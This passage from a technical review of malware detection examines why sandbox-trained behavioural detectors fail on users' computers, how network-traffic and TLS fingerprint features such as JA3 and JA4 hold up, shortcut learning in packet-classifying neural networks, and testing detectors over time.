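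A feature's average availability also matters less when attackers can influence it. Malware that reliably recognises the sandbox always lacks the feature, so the detector catches 40% of that malware however well it performs on other files.

One remedy is to use the static detector whenever the behavioural feature is missing. At 60% availability, this would raise the TPR to 95.4%, better than either detector alone, if the static detector still catches 93% of the files that leave no useful trace. That rate may be too optimistic, because the same malware can resist both kinds of analysis. Protectors are tools that hide code from static analysis and often add checks for sandboxes. Maffia and colleagues found that programs wrapped in protectors were more likely to combine several evasive techniques.

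## Why sandbox-trained detectors fail on users' computers

Developers usually train behavioural detectors on sandbox traces because a sandbox can produce them in bulk. But a sandbox verdict can come too late, as it did for the first nine customers who ran Bad Rabbit. Security products therefore also run a detector on the user's computer to classify programs by what they do there. A detector trained on sandbox traces then has to classify traces from a very different kind of machine.

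### How much one program's behaviour varies

In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied 7.6 million traces that an antivirus company recorded on 5.4 million Windows computers in 2018. The traces came from programs that users had started themselves and that the company's static checks had neither cleared nor blocked. Going by VirusTotal's verdicts a year later, 2,424 of the programs were malware, 1,621 were potentially unwanted programs such as adware, and 22,443 were benign. Each had run on at least ten computers.

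The researchers counted the actions in each trace, such as creating a file or changing a registry key. An average trace contained about 150 actions. For each program, they measured how much the count varied across computers that ran it within the same week, using the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This measure excludes extreme runs, such as one that crashed at the start. The median gap was 59 actions for malware, 19 for unwanted programs and 8 for benign ones.

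One sample of the worm Ramnit behaves differently depending on the computer it runs on. On a vulnerable copy of Windows 7 where the user lacks administrator rights, it exploits a flaw to gain them, which creates 34 mutexes (named locks that programs use to coordinate). On other computers it skips the exploit and creates none of these mutexes. A detector that learned to recognise Ramnit by them in a Windows 7 sandbox would miss it on most other machines.

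Names vary as well as counts. For the typical program, benign or malicious, no complete file name, registry key or command appeared on every computer. Benign programs used mostly the same names when run again on the same computer a week later, but at least half of the malware reused none of its file names. After a week, malware also omitted about six of its earlier actions on average and added about one. Some actions probably disappeared because the malware didn't need to create the same file twice, and others because a download server had shut down.

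Fragments of names are more stable. Avllazagaj and colleagues collected fragments that never occurred in benign traces and checked how many of a malicious program's other traces contained at least one. Fragments of file names from one computer matched 82% of the traces on average, and fragments from three computers matched about 90%. Folder paths needed seven computers to reach their best coverage. These figures are optimistic for a real detector, which would have to choose its fragments without seeing every benign program.

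Variation in how benign programs behave also causes errors. The researchers rebuilt an existing detector that learns what benign programs normally do and flags anything else. When it learned from only one trace per benign program, it flagged most benign runs as abnormal.

### Testing detectors on endpoint traces

Kaya and colleagues used the same company's recordings to measure how this variation affects learned detectors. Their version of the data covers January to July 2018 and contains about a million traces from 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs. For comparison, they gathered sandbox traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from the same period. These came from two commercial sandboxes, one Chinese and one American, that share reports through VirusTotal. Rerunning the old programs would not have worked because much of the malware depended on servers that had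 since gone offline.

The three sources recorded different things, so the researchers kept only six types of action that all of them logged, such as creating files and starting processes. Leaving out the rest did little harm. Training a detector on fuller reports from the Chinese sandbox raised its TPR there from 95.0% to 97.8%, but lowered its TPR on the American sandbox from 60.7% to 53.4%. The extra features evidently carried information mainly about the sandbox that supplied them.

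Programs first seen before 1 April 2018 went into the training data, and later ones into the test data. The endpoint test set contained about 400 malicious and 8,100 benign programs. Many had traces from several computers, so the researchers picked one trace at random from each program's first day and averaged the results over 100 such draws.

They tested three neural networks based on published detectors. The simplest counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace, such as a folder and the file inside it. The second treats the trace as text and combines convolution, which picks out short patterns, with attention, which relates items that may be far apart. The third uses only attention. The table gives each network's TPR at an FPR of 1%.

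| Training traces | Test traces | Pair counts | Convolution and attention | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sandbox | Chinese sandbox | 95.0% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Chinese sandbox | American sandbox | 70.4% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Chinese sandbox | Endpoints | 16.7% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| American sandbox | Endpoints | 17.3% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5% | 43.5% | 42.8% |

At this false positive rate, a detector raises about 81 false alarms in the endpoint test. The best sandbox-trained detector catches about 70 of the 400 malicious programs, and the best endpoint-trained detector catches about 200. The simplest network does best on endpoints in every case.

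Even 17% overstates what a developer with only sandbox traces could expect. Kaya and colleagues trained more than 100 versions of each network with different settings, and each figure in the table is the average of the 20 versions that did best on that row's own test data. Such a developer would have to choose versions by their sandbox scores, and the pair-counting network chosen this way reached between 7.5% and 14.2% on endpoints. When that network was trained on the Chinese sandbox, its versions' ranks on that sandbox had almost no correlation with their ranks on endpoints (0.03).

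### Harder files reach the endpoint

A detector on the user's computer runs only on programs that earlier checks, which use less computation, could not classify. Malware that antivirus engines could not assign to a family made up 23.8% of the malicious programs in the endpoint test, but 4.8% in the sandbox test. Such malware is hard to detect anywhere; the pair-counting network caught only 38.4% of it even when trained and tested on the same sandbox.

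The benign programs on users' computers are also harder to tell from malware. Microsoft had signed nearly 8% of those in the endpoint test, and almost all of the signed programs were updates to its antivirus program, Windows Defender. These updates make sensitive changes to the system, much as malware does. When Kaya and colleagues used them as the only benign test programs, the endpoint-trained detector ranked a random malicious program above a random benign one 62.6% of the time, compared with 87.5% on the full test. The sandbox test contained only two such updates.

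Researchers often discard files on which antivirus engines disagree. Leaving out files flagged by 1 to 19 engines would have removed 27.7% of the endpoint test set and raised the endpoint-trained detector's true positive rate from 49.5% to 66.9%.

The adjusted sandbox test mentioned earlier had the same mix of malware families as the endpoint test, so it gives a rough estimate of how much of the detector's loss came from difficult malware. By that estimate, difficult malware accounts for 30 of the 76.5 percentage points lost between sandbox and endpoints. The adjustment did not change the benign programs, so the other 46.5 points reflect both harder benign programs and the change of machine.

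### Features peculiar to one sandbox

A sandbox runs every program on a copy of the same machine, so its traces resemble each other. Kaya and colleagues measured this resemblance by compressing traces together, which saves more space the more the traces share. The resulting distance ranges from about 0 for nearly identical traces to about 1 for traces with almost nothing in common. Traces of WannaCry ransomware samples were on average 0.16 apart in the Chinese sandbox, 0.44 apart on endpoints, and 0.67 apart when one trace came from the sandbox and the other from an endpoint. For programs from the browser maker Opera, the average distance was 0.05 in the sandbox, 0.69 on endpoints, and 0.70 between the two.

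The detector's confidence fell as the distance between a malware family's endpoint traces and its sandbox traces grew. For the banking malware Emotet, the average score was 90% for endpoint traces at a distance of 0.60, but 60% at 0.75.

Software installed on the sandbox created some of the spurious features. Sogou Explorer, a Chinese web browser, appeared in the traces of 9% of the training programs from the Chinese sandbox, all of them malicious. The operator had probably installed the browser to imitate a Chinese user's computer, and viruses infected it. On endpoints, only 0.2% of the training programs touched the browser, and none of them was malicious. Spotify created the same problem in the American sandbox. The researchers found more than 100 such features.

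One of them was a Chinese bank's program, which the operator probably installed as bait for malware that steals banking details. Bait helps analysts see what malware does, but a detector trained on the resulting trace learns to look for a program that few users have.

Sandboxes also miss ordinary behaviour. On users' computers, the launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloads game files or starts the game, depending on what the user clicks. One sandbox recorded similar downloads, and the other recorded only a log file. Neither recorded the start of a game, so a detector trained on their traces would have no example of a normal launch.

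Adding a second sandbox hardly helped. The pair-counting network reached 17.5% on endpoints when trained on both, against 17.3% for the American sandbox alone.

### Short traces as a false sign of malware

Sandbox-trained detectors also treat very short traces as suspicious, as described earlier. To see whether sandbox evasion was responsible, Kaya and colleagues compared 30 malware families that appeared in both the Chinese sandbox and the endpoint test. Nine families had shorter traces in the sandbox than on endpoints, which suggests that they recognised the sandbox and stopped early. In the sandbox, the detector caught these nine families 89.8% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the other 21, so stopping early had made the nine easier to detect.

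The order reversed on endpoints, with 20.4% for the nine families and 23.3% for the others. This is weak evidence because the nine families had only 49 test programs there, so the difference amounts to one or two programs. The results for all short endpoint traces are more convincing. About a fifth of endpoint traces contained fewer than ten actions, and the detector's TPR was 15% on these, compared with 20% overall.

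### Rejecting unfamiliar traces

The detector could decline to judge endpoint traces that look unfamiliar. Kaya and colleagues added ReAct, a method that limits unusually strong signals inside the network so that its scores better indicate whether an input resembles the training data. They set a cutoff that rejected a chosen share of test traces from the Chinese sandbox, where the detector had been trained, and then applied it to endpoint traces.

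| Rejected in the training sandbox | Malicious endpoint traces rejected | Benign endpoint traces rejected | TPR on the endpoint traces that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.1% | 20.5% | 20.2% |
| 10% | 53.2% | 39.0% | 23.5% |
| 15% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 25.6% |

The last column improves only because the detector judges fewer programs. At the strictest setting, it judges 32.3% of the malware and catches 25.6% of that, or about 8% of all malware. Another method would have to judge the rejected malware, along with nearly half of the benign programs. The operator can't treat rejection as a sign of malware, because so many benign programs are rejected too.

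Developers usually make a detector reject unfamiliar inputs to handle drift over the years, when it still recognises most inputs and the unfamiliar ones are mainly new malware. When a sandbox-trained detector runs on users' computers, much of the input is unfamiliar from the first day. Rejection also cannot correct errors caused by spurious features in the traces that the detector accepts.

### Training on endpoint traces

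Training on endpoint traces nearly triples the TPR, but few organisations can collect them. Collecting them requires monitoring software on many computers and users who agree to share the data. A company doing this also has to block malware it already recognises, so it can record only the malware that gets past its other checks. Kaya and colleagues had about 500 malicious programs for training.

The pair-counting network's TPR rose from 43.0% with one trace per program to 44.8% with two, 49.5% with four and 49.9% with sixteen. In a separate experiment, TPR also rose with the number of training programs, from 35% with a quarter of them to 41% with half and 46% with all.

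A large antivirus company could therefore probably beat 49%. But even if every doubling of the data kept adding five points, 32 times as many programs would give only about 71%. The researchers doubt that more data alone would close the gap with sandbox results, because the files would still be hard to classify and their behaviour would still vary.

A developer with little endpoint data can start from a sandbox-trained network and retrain only its last layer on endpoint traces. With less than 30% of the endpoint training data, this approach gave a true positive rate three to five points higher than training from scratch. With more data, training from scratch was better.

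### Soft labels and invariant learning

Some of the endpoint training labels are doubtful. Kaya and colleagues label a program malicious if more than five VirusTotal engines flag it, so a single engine can decide the label. This rule labelled 6 of the 19 Roblox programs in the training data malicious. The trained detector gave Roblox programs in the test an average score of 40%, although none of them had a malicious label.

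Soft labels replace the sudden jump with a gradual one. If *d* engines flag a program, its training label becomes

*y* = min((*d*/20)^0.75, 1).

A file flagged by five engines now gets a label of 0.35 and one flagged by six gets 0.41, while a file flagged by 20 or more still gets 1. The network no longer has to learn that two nearly identical cases are opposites. The change raised TPR on endpoints from 49.5% to 50.6% for the pair-counting network and from 43.5% to 49.2% for the network with convolution and attention.

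The researchers first changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox training data. The virus family Virut made up 10% of the malicious training programs and Emotet only 0.3%, although Emotet made up 7.6% of the malware in the endpoint test. Changing the mix to match the endpoint training data raised the pair-counting network's TPR from 16.7% to 20.0%. Giving every family equal weight instead lowered it to 15.9%. Matching the mix requires knowing which malware is in circulation, though a company could learn some of this from threat reports.

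Invariant learning then tries to make the network ignore differences between machines. One part of the network, the encoder, converts a trace into a list of numbers, and another part turns those numbers into a score. Ordinary training minimises a loss *L*₀, which measures the errors in the scores. Invariant learning uses pairs of traces, *x* and *x′*, that come from the same program on different machines, and minimises

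*L* = *L*₀ − α × average of cos(enc(*x*), enc(*x′*)).

Here enc(*x*) is the encoder's output. The cosine is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction and lower otherwise. A larger α pushes the encoder harder to treat the two traces alike, for example by ignoring a browser that only one sandbox has installed. If α is too large, the encoder may give every program nearly the same output, leaving the classifier unable to tell programs apart.

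The researchers trained on about 15,000 pairs from the two sandboxes, or on pairs from different endpoints. The best settings raised the sandbox-trained TPR from 20.0% to 21.6%, and the endpoint-trained TPR from 50.6% to 51.8%. Each gain amounts to catching about five or six more malicious programs out of 400, so it could be partly luck. The evidence that the method made scores more consistent is clearer. For the endpoint-trained detector, the standard deviation of scores across a benign program's traces dropped from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points on average. It did not drop for malware, whose behaviour varies more.

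A developer who judged the improved sandbox-trained detector by its sandbox score would probably discard it. On the public benchmark run by Kaya and colleagues, it catches 69.0% of malware in the Chinese sandbox, compared with 93.2% for the standard version. The endpoint-trained detectors catch no more than 10% in that sandbox, so detectors transfer poorly from endpoints to sandboxes as well as from sandboxes to endpoints.

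### How far the results apply

The endpoint data come from 2018 and from one company's customers, and contain only about 900 malicious programs. Choosing the best versions on the test data makes the scores too high by an unknown amount, though this can't explain the low TPR on endpoints. The traces also omit network activity, which might have improved detection. But the detectors read each trace to its end, by which time ransomware may already have encrypted the user's files. A detector that had to act sooner would have less of the trace to use.

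The exact percentages may well have changed, but the mismatch probably remains. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) found twelve traces of AI tools on ordinary reference computers that were absent from all seven sandboxes it tested. Evaluations of recent detectors often don't measure the mismatch. Saul and colleagues, for example, drew their 2026 behaviour reports from seven sandboxes, which gives more variety than one, but they also tested on sandbox reports.

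Kaya and colleagues cannot share the endpoint traces, so they offer to run other researchers' detectors on them and publish the scores on a leaderboard. In January 2026, ten months after the first entries, the leaderboard still listed only their own six detectors.

Detectors trained on endpoint data can also miss attacks. *Whetstones* (2026) describes a detector that learns normal behaviour from endpoint recordings and flags departures from it. Its detection rate fell to between 22% and 42% in a staged attack on Windows computers in which the attackers worked slowly and behaved much like ordinary users.

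## Network traffic as a source of features

Unlike endpoint recordings, network features need no monitoring software on users' computers. A sensor copies the traffic that passes one point, such as the link between an office and the internet, and software turns the copy into features.

### From packets to flows

Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet has headers, which hold addresses and other delivery details, and usually a payload, which holds the application's data. The sensor groups packets into a flow when they share five values: the source and destination addresses, the port number at each end and the protocol. Port numbers identify which program on a computer a packet belongs to. Many researchers merge the two directions of a conversation into one flow.

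Most flow features describe size and timing. Suppose a malicious program keeps one connection open to its control server, sends 310 bytes every 60 seconds and receives 150 bytes back each time. After an hour, the flow's features would include 60 messages sent, 18,600 bytes out, 9,000 bytes in, and an average gap between messages of 60 seconds, with almost no variation. A chat program might produce the same totals, but its gaps would vary with the conversation.

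Totals and averages discard the order of the packets. *Beyond Labeling* (Nadeem, Hammerschmidt and colleagues, 2019) kept the order by comparing sequences of header values from just 20 packets per connection. It used these sequences to group the connections of about 1,100 malware samples by behaviour, such as scanning other machines for open ports. The groups had an error rate of 8.3%, compared with 57.5% for an existing method based on averages. But sequences are noisier, because networks delay some packets and computers resend others.

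Other features come from particular protocols. Before a program connects to a server by name, it usually looks up the server's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), so a sensor can record which domains a machine looked up. The sensor can also read unencrypted requests to websites.

### Advantages and collection problems

Malware that steals data or receives commands has to communicate with its operator, and network traffic captures this communication directly. In *Network-based Analysis and Classification of Malware using Behavioral Artifacts Ordering*, Mohaisen, Alrawi and colleagues (2019) compared four groups of features for recognising the malware family Shady RAT: memory, registry, files and network. Each group alone gave an accuracy between about 55% and 75%, with network features the best. Combining all four raised accuracy above 95%, so network features did not replace the other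 groups.

A sensor records only the traffic that reaches it. A sensor on an office's internet link misses connections between two computers inside the office and everything a laptop does at home. It also records an infected computer's software updates and web browsing, mixed with the malware's traffic. Mohaisen and colleagues propose a filter to separate the two, but in their evaluation they assume that the malware's traffic has already been separated.

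Traffic volume is another difficulty, since some networks carry hundreds of gigabits per second, as Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *CATO*. Software that computes features too slowly loses packets, which makes features such as byte counts wrong. Reading payloads adds to the work and, as Nadeem and colleagues point out, intrudes on users' privacy. Headers reveal less, though a list of the domains a person looked up can still be sensitive.

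Malware that does not use the network produces no traffic to measure. Mohaisen and colleagues excluded such malware, along with malware that encrypts its traffic, which they put at about 20% of families. Network features can also be missing from sandbox traces, as described earlier.

### What encryption leaves visible

Excluding encrypted traffic is no longer practical. In October 2024, more than 93% of pages loaded in Chrome were encrypted, according to Google figures cited in the systematic review *Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025). Nearly all encrypted pages use Transport Layer Security (TLS).

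A TLS connection starts with a handshake. The program that opens the connection sends a Client Hello message, which lists the encryption methods it supports (cipher suites) and includes optional fields (extensions). One extension, the Server Name Indication (SNI), normally gives the name of the site. The server replies with its choices and a certificate that proves its identity.

Newer versions of the protocol hide more of this exchange. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) puts the real Client Hello inside an outer one that may reveal little.

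| Information | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 | TLS 1.3 with ECH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Server's certificate | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Server name (SNI) | Visible | Visible | Hidden |
| Cipher suites and extensions offered | Visible | Visible | Outer message only |
| Addresses and ports | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Packet sizes, directions and timings | Visible | Visible | Visible |

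DNS lookups can be encrypted separately. According to *ProtoTab* (2026), an observer can still see general protocol headers, the order and direction of packets, and the time the sensor captured each one after all these measures.

Classifiers can still identify much encrypted traffic from the data that remains visible. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) compared classifiers on encrypted traffic after removing the server name from all of their inputs. One existing classifier, LEXNet, was right 85% to 87% of the time on CipherSpectrum, a collection of traffic to different websites, and 79% on an older collection.

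### A fingerprint that Chrome broke

Programs differ in the cipher suites and extensions they offer, so a Client Hello can help identify the software that sent it. In 2017, researchers at the software company Salesforce introduced JA3, which combines the TLS version, the cipher suites, the extensions and some details of the cryptography into one short hash. Network operators used lists of JA3 hashes to recognise browsers, automated programs and malware. Sending the same extensions in a different order produces a different hash.

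On 20 January 2023, Chrome began shuffling its extensions for every new connection. Foote, Kumar and Woodson, in *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation*, describe the effect on the network of their employer, Fastly, which delivers web content for other companies. Chrome sends about 15 extensions that it can reorder, which gives nearly

15! ≈ 1.3 × 10¹²

possible orders. Practically every Chrome connection therefore had a new JA3 hash. The share of Chrome connections with the browser's most common hash fell sharply from that day.

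Chrome's developers wanted to stop servers from relying on a fixed order, because such servers could fail when a later version of Chrome changed it. Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence* describes disrupting JA3 as another aim. Either way, the change was an ordinary software update, not an attempt to hide malware. The JA3 hash was still as easy to compute and never missing, but for Chrome it was now random. A detector trained to treat Chrome's usual hash as a sign of harmless traffic would no longer recognise the browser.

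JA4, introduced later in 2023 as part of a set of fingerprints called JA4+, sorts the cipher suites and extensions before hashing them. Matoušek, Ryšavý and Burgetová (2024), in *Experience Report*, give this example:

t12d1909h2_d83cc789557e_7af1ed941c26

The first part is readable. It indicates TLS version 1.2, a server name in the handshake, 19 cipher suites, 9 extensions and a preference for the web protocol HTTP/2. The second part is a hash of the sorted cipher suites, and the third is a hash of the sorted extensions. Shuffling leaves all three unchanged. If an update adds an extension, the count and the third part change, but an analyst can still match the second.

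Sorting also discards information. If one program always sends extensions A, B, C and another always sends C, A, B, JA3 distinguishes them, but JA4 does not if they are otherwise alike. Stamus Networks, which sells network monitoring software, makes this objection but still prefers sorting to leaving the extensions out. Peakhour, another security company, suggests that the shuffling itself could help identify genuine copies of Chrome. JA4 cannot record shuffling, but a detector could use a separate feature for whether a program's extension order changes between connections.

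### How well fingerprints and flow statistics identify malware

Matoušek and colleagues tested JA4 on traffic from 64 malware families and 60 harmless applications, with about half of each group on desktop computers and half on Android. They counted a family as covered if it had at least one fingerprint that no other family or application shared. JA4S is a similar fingerprint of the server's reply.

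| Features combined | Malware families covered | Fingerprints shared by malware and harmless applications |
|---|---|---|
| JA4 | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| JA4 and JA4S | 50.0% | 9.9% |
| JA4, JA4S and server name | 77.4% | 1.0% |

Programs often share a TLS fingerprint because they use the same library to make TLS connections. Adding the server name helps most in telling them apart, but a malware operator can register a new domain cheaply, and Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the name. Overlap was measured within one collection, so the results do not show how long a fingerprint remains useful.

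They also tested JA4X, a fingerprint of how the server's certificate was made. Only 27% of the connections had one, partly because TLS 1.3 encrypts certificates. About a third of the JA4X fingerprints also matched harmless applications.

Lipcsey-Magyar, Madarász and Pekar (2026), in *Beyond JA4+*, trained a random forest on flow statistics (packet counts, sizes and timings) for traffic from the same collection. ECH does not hide these features. The random forest detected 97.2% of the malicious flows, with an F1 score of 0.981. They compare this with a ceiling of 64.9% for fingerprints, which is the share of malware families that had a unique fingerprint in their version of the data. That comparison favours flow statistics, because a fingerprint shared by two malware families but by no harmless program could still detect malware. The random forest was much worse at identifying the malware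 family, with an average F1 score of 0.487.

The high detection score may partly reflect how the researchers recorded the traffic. The desktop malware ran in an online sandbox, while the harmless traffic came from separate recordings. Packet timings depend on the network as well as the program, so a classifier could learn to recognise the sandbox's connection. That feature would be spurious for the same reason as the Chinese browser in Kaya and colleagues' sandbox traces.

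### Models that learn the recording

Researchers have found much clearer examples in neural networks that read raw packets. ET-BERT, for instance, adapts a language model to packet bytes. It first learns to fill in missing bytes in unlabelled traffic, then trains on labelled packets. ET-BERT and similar models identified websites or applications from encrypted traffic with up to 98% accuracy. This was surprising, because well-encrypted data should look random to anyone without the key.

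*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) traced most of this success to how researchers had split their data. Earlier studies that classified single packets had assigned them at random to the training or test set, so packets from one flow ended up in both. TCP, which carries most web traffic, numbers the data in each connection from a random starting point, so packets from the same connection have similar sequence numbers. A model can use these numbers to match a test packet to a training packet and give it the same label, without learning anything about the website.

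Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with every flow kept entirely in either the training or the test set. The task was to identify which of 120 websites a packet belonged to.

| Model | Accuracy with packets split at random | Accuracy with flows kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% |
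| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% |

Pcap-Encoder is the researchers' own model, which they trained to interpret headers and ignore payloads. Some of the drop in the table may come from a difference in training data, since they gave each website equal weight in the whole-flow test but not in the other test. A separate experiment with ET-BERT isolates the cause better. They kept the random split but replaced the sequence numbers, the matching acknowledgement numbers and the timestamps in the test packets with random values. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they randomised the same fields in the training packets as well, the model learned other patterns and accuracy reached 52.2%.

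The first stage of ET-BERT's training contributed almost nothing. A copy that skipped this stage and started from random weights still reached 97.1% on the flawed test.

In their review, Wickramasinghe and colleagues reached similar conclusions by removing fields and retraining. They used ET-BERT and YaTC to distinguish ten websites in each of two collections. With the models' original data preparation, average accuracy was 91% for ET-BERT and 93% for YaTC. It fell to 59% and 68% when the researchers randomised the addresses, ports, server names, sequence numbers, timestamps and other fields that vary with the session or the state of the network.

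They also tested the developers' suggestion that the models could find patterns in encrypted data. Given only encrypted payloads, ET-BERT was right about 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. YaTC reached about 30%, and its accuracy was the same when they replaced the payload with random bytes. It rose to about 40% when they used identical filler bytes instead, which left length as the only clue. YaTC was evidently using only the length of the data.

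The case for ignoring IP addresses is less clear. In the whole-flow test, Zhao and colleagues gave a random forest selected header fields from each packet. Its F1 score was 0.78 with IP addresses and 0.39 without them. Wickramasinghe and colleagues advise against using them because addresses change and can tie a model to one network. Zhao and colleagues treat the choice as a design decision, since a classifier for one network might benefit from addresses. Finding out whether the addresses stay informative would require a test on later traffic from that network, rather than on the original recordings.

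The random forest also did better than Pcap-Encoder, whose F1 score was 0.69, and it ran far faster. The slowest neural network took about 2,000 times as long as the random forest to classify the same data.

Despite these failures, encrypted flows can still be identified. Most of the results above concern single packets, which contain little information once the shortcuts are gone. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models several packets from each flow, still keeping flows whole, netFound identified the website 90.8% of the time. Its inputs include packet sizes and the intervals between packets.

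### Drift in traffic

Even when flows are kept whole, the training and test data still come from the same period. Zhang (2024), in *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, used several years of network data from a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. Zhang found that the data drifted even when the set of features stayed the same. Zhang therefore proposed features that relate the records of different machines, because these relationships may be more stable than the behaviour of a single machine.

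Public collections of traffic also show how much networks have changed. Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured the share of unencrypted sessions in four collections that researchers often use to test classifiers of encrypted traffic. It was 98.9% in ISCXVPN2016, 94.7% in USTC-TFC2016, 89.3% in ISCXTor2016 and 69.7% in a collection of mobile application traffic. In Chrome, by contrast, 93% of pages are encrypted, and the difference between sessions and page loads can't explain so large a gap. Some of the encrypted sessions in the four collections used ciphers that TLS 1.3 no longer allows.

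This matters because USTC-TFC2016 is a common test of malware detection. All six models in the table above separated its malicious packets from its harmless ones with at least 97.6% accuracy, even with flows kept whole. But almost all of the sessions are unencrypted, and the malware ran in controlled environments, so these scores are weak evidence that the models would do as well on current malware traffic.

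### How many packets to wait for

A traffic classifier also needs a rule for when to stop collecting packets. Waiting for more packets can improve its features, but it delays classification, and the connection may do harm in the meantime. Developers often choose a fixed number, such as 10 or 50 packets, and then select features separately.

Wan and colleagues built CATO to choose a set of features *F* together with the number of packets *n* from which to compute them. Each pair *x* = (*F*, *n*) has a cost, such as the time to reach a verdict, and a performance, such as the F1 score. CATO searches for the pairs on the Pareto front, where no other pair is better on one measure without being worse on the other. An operator can then choose among these according to how much delay is acceptable.

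Testing every pair of feature set and packet count is practical only for very small problems. With six features and up to 50 packets, there are 2⁶ × 50 = 3,200 pairs, and testing them all took five days. With 25 features, it would take more than 7,000 years. The full version of CATO has 67 features.

CATO therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a model of the results so far to decide what to test next. It begins by discarding features that have no mutual information with the label. Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label. Each remaining feature *f* then gets a starting probability of belonging to a good set:

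*P*(*f*) = (1 − δ) × *I*(*f*) / *I*max + δ/2.

Here *I*(*f*) is the feature's mutual information and *I*max is the highest value for any feature. CATO sets δ to 0.4, so the most informative feature starts at 0.8 and a nearly uninformative one at about 0.2. Less informative features can still be selected because they may need few resources or be useful in combination. CATO also initially favors using fewer packets.

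For each pair it tries, CATO generates a program that computes only the chosen features, trains a classifier on them, and measures the speed and F1 score of the whole system. Adding up the time each feature takes on its own would be less accurate, because features can share work, as when the program reads a header once to compute two features from it. CATO updates its model with the measurements and picks another pair, usually stopping after 50. On the problem with 3,200 pairs, it came very close to the true Pareto front after 87 tries on average, while random search needed 1,469.

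The researchers tested CATO on recognising 28 types of internet-connected device, such as cameras. A standard method that chose ten features from the first 10 packets had an F1 score of 0.970 and took 7.9 seconds. CATO found a different set that needed only 3 packets, scored 0.979 and took 0.1 seconds. Most of the time saved came from waiting for fewer packets. CATO was more than 3,600 times faster than methods that waited for the connection to end.

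CATO's advantage was smaller for identifying six web applications on a university network. Its F1 score was 0.960, with a delay of 0.54 seconds. Two standard methods scored slightly higher, 0.963 and 0.962, but took 2.6 and 19 times as long. On one processor core, without losing packets, CATO could classify up to 3.7 times as many connections per second as methods that waited for each connection to end.

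CATO's search works less well if the developer sets no upper limit on packets. In the device test, the best-scoring version it found without a limit waited for up to about 42,000 packets and had an F1 score of 0.984, compared with 0.994 when the limit was 10 packets.

CATO looks for features that take little work to collect and give accurate predictions, but it does not measure brittleness. Its candidate features include TCP window size, the amount of data a computer can currently accept. Wickramasinghe and colleagues advise against this feature because it varies with congestion and available memory. A search that trains and tests on traffic from one network could still select it, since it takes little work to collect and may predict the label there. CATO's web application classifier ran on the same university network that supplied its training data, so the test would not have exposed this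 problem. A developer who expects to move the classifier to another network could remove such features from the candidates before the search, or measure performance on traffic from a different network.

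## How features lose their value over time

A developer can test a detector on a different network or a different set of computers now, but testing it on next year's software means waiting a year. Researchers avoid the wait by training on files from before a chosen past date and testing on files from after it.

### Testing in order of time

A random split ignores dates, so a detector may be trained on files from December and tested on files from the previous March. If a new malware family appeared in June, a random split would put some of its files in the training data, so the test would not measure whether the detector could catch that family before training on it.

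Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues set out three rules for testing Android malware detectors in *TESSERACT* (2019). Every training file must be older than every test file. The benign and malicious files in each test period must all date from that period, because otherwise a classifier can succeed by telling old software from new. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware, which the study puts at about 10% for Android. *Evaluating Feature Robustness for Windows Malware Family Classification* (Duby, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports that testing in time order lowered F1 scores by about 0.20.

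Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a summary score, the area under time (AUT). If *f(k)* is the F1 score in test period *k* and there are *N* periods, then

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ (*f(k)* + *f(k + 1)*)/2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1.

A detector with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in three successive periods has an AUT of 0.725. A single number makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't show that this detector's F1 score fell to 0.4 in the last period.

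Evaluations that follow the rules can still give inconsistent results. In *Breaking out from the Tesseract* (2025), Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues tested detectors on two Android collections that covered the same period and followed the rules, and performance differed strikingly between the two. They identified five further sources of bias. A drop in F1 on one collection is therefore weak evidence of how fast detectors age in general.

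Dating the files is also hard, because malware authors can change the compilation date in a Windows program's header. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) discarded about 10% of their EMBER2024 files because the header date did not fit the date VirusTotal first received the file.

### Twelve years of Android apps

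In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, omitting 2015 because too few were available. They extracted 2,390 static features like DREBIN's, such as permissions and network addresses, and 17,483 behavioural features from VirusTotal's sandbox reports. Another 2,793 features describe each app's call graph, which maps which functions call which others. These are also static, but the researchers group them separately.

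They trained several models on apps from 2013 and tested them on later apps. The table gives the F1 scores of LightGBM, a decision-tree model.

| Features | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.916 | 0.403 | 0.357 |
| Behavioural | 0.852 | 0.347 | 0.253 |
| Call graph | 0.915 | 0.326 | 0.298 |
| Best combination | 0.926 | 0.397 | 0.479 |

The last row overstates the benefit of combining features, because Kamol and colleagues tried several combinations and reported whichever scored highest in each test period. The best combination for 2018–2025 used only static and call-graph features. Adding behavioural features to that pair lowered F1 to 0.454, and adding them to static features alone raised F1 only from 0.357 to 0.377.

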